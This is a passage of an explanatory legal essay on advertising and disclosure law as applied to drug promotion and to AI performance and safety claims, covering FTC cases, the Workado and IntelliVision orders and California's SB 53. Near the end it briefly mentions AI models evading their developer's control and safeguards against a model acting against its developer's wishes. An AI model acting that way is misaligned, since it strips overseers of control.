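Companies seldom fought these cases to a verdict because a conviction could exclude them from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and low-income people. For most drug makers, exclusion would cost far more than a settlement. The main rulings on free speech therefore came from cases against individuals and from lawsuits in which companies sued the regulator first.

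The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that stopped electric utilities from encouraging people to use electricity. Courts still apply its four questions:

1. Does the advertisement concern something lawful, and is it not misleading? If it fails here, the government may ban it.
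2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no broader than necessary?

*Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) concerned the fourth question. Sellers of dietary supplements wanted to make four health claims, including that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease. FDA refused because scientists did not sufficiently agree on the claims. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FDA had to consider whether a disclaimer, such as a statement that the evidence was inconclusive, would be enough. The court would still allow a ban if the evidence against a claim outweighed the evidence for it, or if FDA could show that disclaimers would confuse people.

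The judges in *Pearson* assumed that disclaimers can work, which is a question of fact. When FDA later tested such wording on consumers, many failed to tell strong evidence from weak. A court that took these results seriously might allow more bans than the judges seemed to expect.

### When the speech is the crime

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug. The government recorded him recommending it for unapproved uses to a doctor cooperating with investigators, and a jury convicted him of a misdemeanor. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York voted two to one to throw out the conviction.

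The prosecutors argued that they had used Caronia's words only as evidence of the drug's intended use. The majority did not believe them, because the prosecution had relied entirely on what he said and the trial judge had told the jury that salespeople may not promote off-label uses. The court then found the restriction too broad. It reasoned that doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem off-label, so it made little sense to keep truthful information about those uses from them, and that the government could instead require disclaimers or limit off-label prescribing itself. In dissent, Judge Debra Ann Livingston wondered whether prosecutors could ever again use promotional speech to prove intended use.

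The ruling protected only speech that was truthful and not misleading. The government had not tried to prove that Caronia's statements were false.

In *Amarin v. FDA* (2015), a drug company used this defense to get permission in advance. Amarin sold Vascepa, a purified fish oil that FDA had approved for people with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. A trial showed that it also lowered triglycerides in people with less extreme levels. FDA declined to approve that use because it doubted that lowering their triglycerides would prevent heart attacks. Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Amarin could tell doctors about the trial and that FDA could not prosecute the company for truthful, non-misleading speech.

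Engelmayer went through the proposed statements and had Amarin disclose, among other things, that nobody had determined Vascepa's effect on cardiovascular disease and death. He also warned that a fair statement can become misleading as new studies appear. In a later settlement, FDA agreed to review up to two of Amarin's proposed communications a year.

A large trial reported in 2018 found that Vascepa did reduce heart attacks and strokes in high-risk patients, and FDA approved that use in 2019. Supporters of freer speech can fairly say that doctors benefited from hearing about the drug earlier, while those who favor restriction can reply that Amarin paid for the trial that settled the question, and that a company allowed to advertise without such a trial might not have paid for one.

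### When the speech is only evidence

The government did better in *United States v. Facteau* (2023). William Facteau and Patrick Fabian were executives at Acclarent, which made a small balloon called Stratus for use after sinus surgery. The FDA had cleared it to hold the sinus open and release salt water, but according to Lipez (2023), Acclarent had designed it to release a steroid, Kenalog. The holes in the balloon were the right size for Kenalog, while salt water ran straight out.

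FDA refused to extend the clearance without a new application. It halted one clinical study as too risky, and a second stopped after reports of adverse events. Acclarent sold Stratus for use with steroids anyway. Its trainers taught surgeons using Kenalog, a steroid, or coffee creamer, which looks similar. At one conference, staff on the American side of the booth avoided discussing steroid use and sent curious surgeons to the international side, where colleagues would explain it.

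The jury convicted both men of misdemeanors but found no intent to defraud or mislead. On appeal, the men argued that the jury should not have considered truthful promotion at all. Judge Kermit Lipez, writing for the federal appeals court in Boston, rejected this. The crime was distributing a device for a use that FDA had not cleared, and the promotional statements helped prove what that use was. The Supreme Court had held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that prosecutors may use a person's words to prove motive or intent. Prosecutors also had the balloon's design, the regulatory strategy and internal emails, whereas the case against Caronia had consisted of his sales talk.

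The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023) objects that the court upheld criminal convictions even though the jury had found no false or misleading statements. The foundation had argued that the rules discriminate by what is said and who says it. Its complaint has some force, although Acclarent's conduct was a poor test case for honest scientific exchange. A seller of a cleared device can apparently make true statements about an unapproved use only as long as prosecutors lack enough other evidence to combine with them.

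Free-speech rulings have not ended civil cases either. Krause, in *Truth, Falsity, and Fraud*, observed that *Caronia* had barely affected False Claims Act settlements. In some later cases, such as a $350 million settlement with Shire in 2017, the settlement papers focused on payments to doctors and barely mentioned off-label promotion, according to Skadden's *Recent Settlements Suggest Off-Label Cases* (2017). Judges have also questioned the link between off-label promotion and a false claim. In a 2016 case about Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor, the appeals court in New York doubted that anyone had knowingly certified a prescription as on-label, and said that the False Claims Act was not a "back-door regulatory regime" (discussed in Mintz's *The Past, Present, and Future of Government Regulation of Off-Label Communications* (2017)).

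Despite that doubt, plaintiffs can still win such cases at trial. In March 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey ordered Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, to pay $1.64 billion after a jury found that its off-label promotion of two HIV drugs had caused nearly 160,000 false claims. Two former sales representatives had pursued the case without the Justice Department. Janssen appealed the ruling.

FDA has become more permissive about what drug companies tell doctors and stricter about consumer advertising. Its January 2025 guidance gives companies more room to present studies of unapproved uses to doctors. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Finalizes Its SIUU Guidance* (2025), companies still should not imply that a study reflects more general experience with the product than it does. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank quoted in Ferrarin's *FDA Off-Label Drug Guidance* (2025),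 worries that doctors rarely have time to examine the evidence behind a slide. In September 2025, FDA announced thousands of warning letters to drug companies over misleading advertisements, along with about 100 cease-and-desist letters.

### An accurate score that misleads

Suppose Corvane, the invented AI developer, advertises that "Corvane 4 solves 80% of problems" on a coding benchmark. The number is correct, but it is based on the best of ten attempts at each problem. Customers get one attempt, and with one attempt the model solves 55%.

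A regulator that wanted to stop the advertisement would argue that it fails the first *Central Hudson* question because it misleads customers into expecting 80%. *Caronia* would not help Corvane, since the judges protected speech that was both truthful and not misleading, and an accurate number can still mislead. Corvane would answer that its customers are engineers who know how such tests work. If the court agreed that the score was only potentially misleading, *Pearson* would support requiring a disclosure rather than a ban. The disclosure could read "best of ten attempts; 55% when given a single attempt".

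Corvane's slogan "96% safe", which it drew from a fraud test, is harder to fix because any honest disclaimer would contradict it. The government would have a good argument that the slogan is actually misleading and may therefore be banned.

*Facteau* would be of limited help to the regulator. Acclarent needed clearance to sell Stratus for delivering steroids, so prosecutors could use the company's statements to prove a separate offense. An American developer generally needs no clearance to sell a coding assistant, so if Congress made it illegal to advertise coding scores without approval, the advertisement itself would be the offense, as in *Caronia*. Regulators could more easily use advertisements as evidence under a law that attached duties to a product's intended purpose, as the EU's AI Act does.

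Required disclosures face an easier test. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. The number of attempts would qualify. A statement that "benchmarks do not measure real ability" probably would not, because experts disagree about it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court also objected to a required notice that could have drowned out the advertiser's own message. A legislator should therefore not require the full scope statement in every advertisement. A short qualification beside the number, with a link to the rest, would be much easier to defend.

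### A ban, a disclosure or a contract

The best argument for strong restrictions comes from the Neurontin case. Warner-Lambert could have sought approval for migraine but decided that selective publication would be more profitable. Doctors could not see the missing trials, so more debate among them would not have solved the problem. AI customers likewise cannot see a developer's unpublished runs, and they usually have less training in reading the published ones than doctors have in reading trials.

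The case against restriction is that the seller often knows the most about its product. A hospital choosing between two models would rather have an imperfect test result than none. A rule that punishes every omission would lead companies to replace numbers with vague praise such as "our most capable model yet", which is much harder to prosecute than "80%". Regulators are also slow and sometimes wrong, and the evidence that penalties against drug companies improved prescribing is weak.

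For scores such as Corvane's 80%, disclosure seems clearly better than a ban, because the number is useful once readers know how the evaluator obtained it. Bans are better for claims that no short qualification can fix. An evaluator can also limit claims by contract before any regulator is involved.

| | Ban | Required disclosure | Contract condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the 80% claim | Corvane may not advertise the score | Corvane must add the single-attempt result | Corvane may quote the evaluator's result only with the agreed wording |
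| Free-speech risk in the US | High, unless the claim is actually misleading | Lower, if the text is short and factual | Low, if the evaluator is private |
| Who enforces it | A regulator or prosecutor | A regulator | The evaluator |
| Main weakness | Customers lose a useful number | Readers may skip the qualification | It does not cover tests the developer runs itself |

The First Amendment limits the government, so a private testing firm has much more freedom to set conditions than a regulator does. A government institute would have to be more careful, because American courts sometimes strike down conditions that officials attach to a benefit in order to control speech. A private firm such as Pell can forbid Corvane by contract to call the model "safe", but if it sues Corvane for breaking that term, other developers may hire a less demanding firm.

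## When is it unlawful to say that tests prove an AI product's performance?

If Pell decides not to sue Corvane over the "96% safe" slide, the FTC and Corvane's competitors still can, without a contract with Corvane or a list of approved uses. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices across most of American commerce, and the federal Lanham Act lets companies sue over a competitor's false advertising. Both laws set a stricter standard for a seller who says that tests prove something.

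### What the FTC has to show

The FTC asks what claims an advertisement conveys, whether they are false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and whether they matter to buyers. Judge Srinivasan (2015) set out this test for the federal appeals court in Washington in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*. An advertisement conveys a claim if at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would probably understand it to make that claim, so Corvane could be liable even if most of its customers guessed that "96% safe" referred only to fraud.

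A claim is "material" if it is likely to affect a buyer's decision. The FTC (1983) presumes that express claims are material, so a company that puts a score in its headline will struggle to argue that the score was unlikely to influence buyers. The agency does not have to prove intent to deceive.

A company can also break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. If Corvane advertises a refusal rate in May and first tests it in June, it lacked evidence when it made the claim, and a good result in June does not make the May claim lawful. The FTC may still consider the June test when it decides whether a case is worth bringing, whether gaps in earlier evidence mattered, and how broad an order should be.

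How much evidence a seller needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A seller needs little evidence to claim that a chatbot writes livelier emails, but much more to claim that it gives harmless health advice. Cost is also a weaker excuse for an AI developer than for a drug company, because running a few thousand extra prompts is far cheaper than running a clinical trial.

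### Pomegranate juice and the word "proven"

The FTC distinguishes efficacy claims from establishment claims. "Corvane 4 refuses to help with fraud" is an efficacy claim, for which Corvane needs a reasonable basis. "Independently verified" is an establishment claim, because it implies that proof exists. If an establishment claim names a specific kind of proof, the seller must have that kind. If the claim is vaguer, such as "medically proven", the seller must have enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the relevant field.

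The pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful, its owners and a sister company together spent more than $35 million on over a hundred medical studies. POM Wonderful then advertised the results selectively.

| What POM advertised | What it left out |
|---|---|
| A 30% decrease in arterial plaque, from a study of 19 patients | Two larger studies, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference |
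| Blood flow to the heart improved by 17% | Two of the three measures of blood flow showed no significant benefit, and the placebo group had started out in worse condition |
| A marker of prostate cancer took 54 months to double instead of 15 | The study had no control group, and all the patients had received treatments that often slow the marker anyway |
| Men were 50% more likely to report better erections | The figure came from a one-question test that nobody had validated; the validated questionnaire showed nothing close to a significant effect |

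The FTC found that 36 of POM's advertisements and other promotional items made false or misleading claims, and that 34 of them made establishment claims. The court upheld the FTC's finding of liability. POM had called some of its studies "promising", "initial" or "preliminary", but the FTC thought that a positive adjective did little to qualify a result described in glowing terms. A statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have been an adequate qualification.

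Sellers can still mention research. According to Srinivasan, the advertisements were wrong to present the studies as convincing evidence, but could have described the studies in enough detail for consumers to judge. An AI developer that publishes a score with its version, setup and margin of error is therefore in a much better legal position than one that publishes a bar chart labelled "proven".

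The court also held that the FTC could require POM to have at least one randomized, controlled human trial before claiming that its products treat or prevent a disease, but had not justified a blanket requirement of two. The judges could rely on cardiologists and urologists who largely agreed that such claims need randomized trials. AI evaluators have no comparable consensus. OpenAI and ARC Prize, for example, argued over test setups. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the standard of evidence for AI performance claims as still developing.

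### When a competitor sues

A competitor suing under the Lanham Act usually has to prove that an advertisement is false or misleading, not just that the seller had no evidence for it. This is a heavier burden than the FTC's, and consumers cannot sue under the Act.

A competitor's burden is lighter if the advertisement says that tests prove the claim. The competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it, without running a better test to prove the claim false. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), Quaker State had advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better against wear at startup. Its tests showed that the oil reached the parts of a cold engine faster. But oil left over from the last drive protects those parts in the meantime, and the tests had not shown less wear. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that it was false to say tests proved better protection.

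The court said a competitor can challenge such an advertisement by arguing either that the test was too unreliable to support the conclusion or that it was reliable but measured something else. Quaker State lost on the second ground, which is the legal equivalent of poor construct validity. A competitor of Corvane could accept every number in Pell's log and still argue that refusing fraud requests does not prove that a model is safe.

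Scientific debate is an important exception. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the same court dismissed a claim over a journal article that favored one maker's drug for premature babies. It reasoned that courts should not judge conclusions about contested science when the authors had not faked their data and had disclosed their methods. A developer would probably argue that the same reasoning protects its technical reports. The argument is weaker for a launch post that omits the methods.

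Courts do not seem to have ruled on a leading developer's benchmark score in such a suit. One likely reason is that the plaintiff would have to show its own test records to the other side's lawyers, and few developers can be confident that all their own comparisons would hold up under that scrutiny. Scores also go out of date quickly, so a court might not grant an injunction until after the seller has moved on to another model.

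### Workado: 98%, 74% and 53%

The FTC's case against Workado is the clearest example of a government agency examining an AI accuracy claim. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that marked sentences as likely to be written by a human or an AI. On its website, the company claimed the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

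According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no text from the other AI systems that Workado listed. The students also tested the model on several kinds of text and published the results. Workado advertised the result for academic text and ran no tests on the marketing copy that its customers were likely to submit.

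| Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | The advertised accuracy, which came from tests on academic text |
| 74.5% | The model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written text that was not academic |
| 53.2% | The share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model recognized as AI-written |

The last two figures are easy to confuse, and the FTC confused them in its April 2025 press release, which gave 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". Crowell & Moring repeated this. Accuracy also counts the human texts that a detector correctly identifies as human. If the students' test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both figures came from the same run, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts.

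The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau called the tool "no better than a coin toss", which is fair for an editor trying to catch AI-written articles, who would miss nearly half of them. A student who had written her own essay would run a much smaller risk of a false accusation. The FTC's lawyers reported the figures correctly in the complaint, but somebody made an error when shortening them for the public, much as Corvane's staff did with Pell's log. The error does not help Workado, because 74.5% is also far below 98%.

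Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none, and issued it on 21 August 2025. These are its terms:

| Subject | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Claims | Workado may not advertise how well any AI detector works unless the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence, judged alongside all other relevant evidence |
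| Test evidence | It must keep its test protocols, data and statistical analysis, its reasons for choosing the metrics, its steps to keep training material out of the test, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suits the expected uses |
| Customers | It must email subscribers a notice written by the FTC within 180 days, and do the same for people who subscribe during the year after the order |
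| Staff | It must give the order to its directors, managers and relevant employees, and collect signed receipts |
| Reports | It must file a sworn compliance report after one year and then annually for three years, and report bankruptcy or major changes in the business within 14 days |
| Records | For ten years, it must create records of its advertisements, finances, staff and compliance, and keep each for five years; it must also keep the evidence for and against each claim for five years after last making it |
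| Monitoring | It must answer FTC requests within ten days and permit interviews; FTC staff may pose as customers |
| Duration | The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the FTC sues over a violation |

Workado paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088, according to Crowell & Moring. The term on test evidence is the most useful one for other developers because it requires a written explanation of how the test data relate to the product's expected use. In 2023, Workado would have had to explain how research abstracts were similar enough to marketing copy to serve as test data for it.

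The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), a notice inviting public comment, described a useful duty that is missing from the issued order. The company would have had to post a summary of the evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The issued order's definitions still refer to a provision on a "public statement". The agency told commenters that it had made no modifications, so the notice may have described an earlier draft.

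The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Workado, LLC., FTC File No. 232-3092* (2025) supported the settlement but also asked for independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for independent testing too, and wanted Workado to publish its detectors' performance. The FTC declined, replying that a ban on unsupported claims was enough. Customers therefore still have to trust that Workado has the evidence, or wait for the FTC to check.

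### IntelliVision and the meaning of "bias"

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software, mostly to companies that built it into products such as home security systems. It told business customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market, and it advertised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website.

IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which tests face recognition software and publishes the results. In its complaint in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC relied mainly on the false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to recognize that two pictures show the same person. IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the top 100 by that measure in December 2023. Their error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. The "millions of faces" on which the company had supposedly trained the software came from about 100,000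 people, whose pictures it had altered to create additional images.

IntelliVision settled in December 2024, and the order became final the next month, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). While the company was still making its claims, evidence contradicting them was on a public government website. Such public evidence is rare for AI products, and it made the case unusually easy to prove.

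The "zero bias" claim was harder to judge because people disagree about what bias means. It could refer to unequal error rates, the developer's intentions, or carelessness in training. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted for the complaint without choosing a definition. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) explained that the company could have specified what it meant. Because it did not, he reasoned, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

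Ferguson's reasoning would make it harder for developers to advertise a model as "safe" or "aligned". A reasonable customer might think that a safe model refuses dangerous requests, gives reliable medical advice, protects private data or doesn't delete files. A company that has tested only whether its model refuses dangerous requests would have to say so. Developers could reply that such words are puffery, vague praise that no reasonable buyer treats as fact. That reply is plausible for "our smartest model yet", but much less so for "96% safe" or for a slogan with a table of safety scores underneath.

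### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. After an investigation found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement in September 2024 under the state's consumer protection law.

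To interpret that rate, a reader needs to know what counts as a severe hallucination and what the 100,000 refers to. A summary could contain several minor hallucinations without affecting the advertised figure. By the rule of three, Pieces would also need to test about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 100,000 summaries.

Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a metric, it must either define it and explain how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that the company denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Pieces also objected to Paxton's description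 of the agreement, which included no financial penalty. No court ruled on whether the rate was accurate, and the settlement doesn't give the true figure.

### The record to late 2026

According to Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), the FTC started more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many involved claims made to other businesses, so a developer can't assume that the agency acts only against consumer advertising. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied misleading sales material for others to use. If Corvane gave its slide to a reseller, both companies could face charges.

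Most of these cases involve cruder claims than a disputed benchmark score. DoNotPay, for example, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and paid $193,000 to settle allegations that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, brought its first such cases in 2024, against investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI. Shareholders have filed similar lawsuits against public companies. Such cases can also cover a score in an investor presentation, but the plaintiffs have to connect the score to the company's securities.

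Companies can also challenge a competitor's advertising before the National Advertising Division (NAD), an industry body that reviews national campaigns. This is usually quicker and cheaper than going to court. The NAD's recommendations are not binding, and the FTC judges advertisements independently, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers read the NAD's decisions. Fleischaker lists three problems that the NAD keeps finding in AI advertising: features announced before they exist, demonstrations that the product can't reliably repeat, and productivity claims based on users' impressions.

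In June 2025 the NAD examined the study behind Microsoft's advertised claim that between 67% and 75% of users said its Copilot assistant made them more productive, depending on how long they had used it. The NAD found that the study measured what users thought about their productivity, but not productivity itself. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said that it would comply. As in the engine oil case, the issue was that the test measured something different from what was advertised, and the NAD could settle it without running a test.

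Britain's advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, and European Union law lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims. A European ruling on an advertised AI score is harder to find. The nearest decision may be one by Italy's competition authority, which in January 2026 closed an investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek over inadequate warnings about hallucinations. DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly. The authority did not rule that the company had broken the law, and the case did not concern an inflated score.

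### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The statement mainly targets developers that secretly steer a model's answers toward ideological or other goals that users would not expect. The FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to invite comments until 31 July. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

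The FTC quotes AI companies' marketing as evidence that they have promised users the best answer the technology can give, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). A developer that deliberately makes its model do something else, without disclosing it, may then be deceiving users. The FTC does not have the same objection to hallucinations, which it attributes to the limits of the technology.

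A developer could avoid liability by disclosing the steering prominently. Fine print or terms of service would not be enough, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance and that asking for comments on one is unusual.

The proposal is also part of a dispute between the federal government and the states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to write it, and the agency argues that federal law overrides state laws that push developers to distort their models' outputs. It names Colorado's AI law, which it thinks encourages companies to alter answers to avoid liability for discrimination. Whether the law has that effect is contested, and a policy statement can't settle the question.

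The proposal's most useful idea for evaluation claims is that general marketing can create a specific expectation about how a model works. But the proposal would add little to the law on test scores. The exception for hallucinations does not protect a company that advertises a false hallucination rate, because the rate is an objective claim that needs evidence whatever causes the errors.

### Is the existing law enough?

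In January 2025, before becoming chairman, Ferguson warned that regulators who "charge headlong" into AI could strangle the technology. Someone who shares that worry can make a good case that advertising law already covers the main problems. Workado shows that a seller can't advertise a score from one kind of text as if it applied to another. The law was also enforced against IntelliVision for using an undefined word and against POM for hiding its bad results. It applies to new benchmarks immediately, whereas a statute listing approved tests would be out of date within months.

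The rules are harder to apply to a leading developer's benchmark table. The FTC could argue that readers would take the unequal ARC-AGI-3 comparison in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra post as like-for-like. OpenAI would point to its footnote and to the expertise of its customers. It could also say that the difference was not material, since Astra led the models in the table by a wide margin on the standard setup too. That might well be enough for OpenAI to win, even though the table was misleading.

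Meta's claim for Llama 4 Maverick looks more vulnerable, because the gap in ranking between the advertised model and the released one was large enough that it could easily have changed a developer's choice. Meta would answer that it mentioned the experimental version in the same sentence as the claim. No regulator seems to have tested that defense. The FTC has recently demanded documents and testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has not announced a case over a benchmark score.

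Even a successful case would usually come too late. Workado stopped making its 98% claim in June 2024, 14 months before the final order. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way of winning refunds in court. A small company might fear 20 years of compliance paperwork, but a large one could treat it as a minor burden after a successful launch.

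The bigger weakness is that few people can see the evidence. IntelliVision's poor results and the students' tests were both public, and the FTC could compare them with the advertisements. The FTC can demand the records of a developer's private test runs, but since 1984 it has preferred to investigate companies one at a time. Before then, it had sent the same demand for evidence to many companies in an industry, but it concluded that these "rounds" were expensive and achieved little more than individual investigations.

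That conclusion is worth reconsidering for AI, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, they make similar claims about the same benchmarks, and their test logs are already digital. The FTC could ask each of them for the evidence behind one headline score per launch. The law's substance seems mostly adequate for false or exaggerated scores, but developers have no general duty to keep the kind of test records that Workado must now keep. Requiring those records before a violation would be a small burden for a competent developer and would let investigators check a claim while the model was still on sale.

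## What may developers say about the safety of frontier models?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, even without a violation. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about that risk.

Most safety claims by companies are about dangers too small for SB 53 to cover. Those claims are subject to general consumer law, which Florida and the FTC are both using against AI developers, and to securities law once a company offers shares to the public.

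### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 applies to frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

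Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
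- the other steps it took under its own safety framework.

A developer may put all this in a system card. The word "summaries" gives it wide discretion over how much detail to include. If Corvane were large enough, it could probably write that it had tested Corvane 4 for biological dangers with some help from an outside firm and that the results fell below its threshold. The statute does not require developers to report the number of questions, the safeguards in place or the margin of error. It encourages but does not require them to follow industry best practice, such as the STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

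A developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's intended uses. Unlike drug law, it does not stop them from advertising the model for other uses.

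### The ban on misleading statements

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework.

"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. A single incident must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The ban would almost certainly not cover Corvane's "96% safe" slide, which rested on requests for help with fraud, or a false claim that a chatbot never encourages suicide.

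The ban applies wherever a statement appears, so it should cover a launch post or an interview as well as a system card. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a wrong figure acts in good faith, but a court might not find the statement reasonable if the correct figure was in a test log that nobody had opened.

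The legislature weakened this part of the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The statute does not specify whether a misleading sentence repeated in a hundred advertisements counts as one violation or a hundred.

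SB 53's penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but can't be fined under it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a competitor or a misled customer would have to sue under another law.

Employees may matter more than the fines. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating when staff who work on the most serious safety risks report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response. Insiders started most of the big off-label cases against drug companies, and AI developers' own employees are the people most likely to know about an unpublished test. But SB 53 gives them no share of the penalty, while a whistleblower under the False Claims Act could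 earn millions of dollars.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act now defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York,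 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The European Union relies more on private disclosure to a regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter promise to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. In it, they explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The description of those conditions is close to a scope statement, but the public may see only a summary of the report.

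| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties in the AI Act |
| Who sees the test results | The public, in summary | The public, through a transparency report | The AI Office in detail; the public in summary, where needed to deal with the risks |
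| Misleading public statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk | Left mainly to consumer law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, as announced by the governor's office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's approach has the clear advantage that specialists read the full evidence. But customers can't compare a launch post with a report that only the AI Office has, and the office's main job is to control risks rather than check advertisements.

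### When the developer writes its own rules

SB 53 requires each large developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The developer's own wording therefore partly determines whether a later claim to have followed the framework is misleading.

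In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes, and OpenAI had released it without them.

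OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work on its own over long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that it could work on its own for that long. The Midas Project cannot take the dispute to court itself because only the attorney general can enforce this part of the law.

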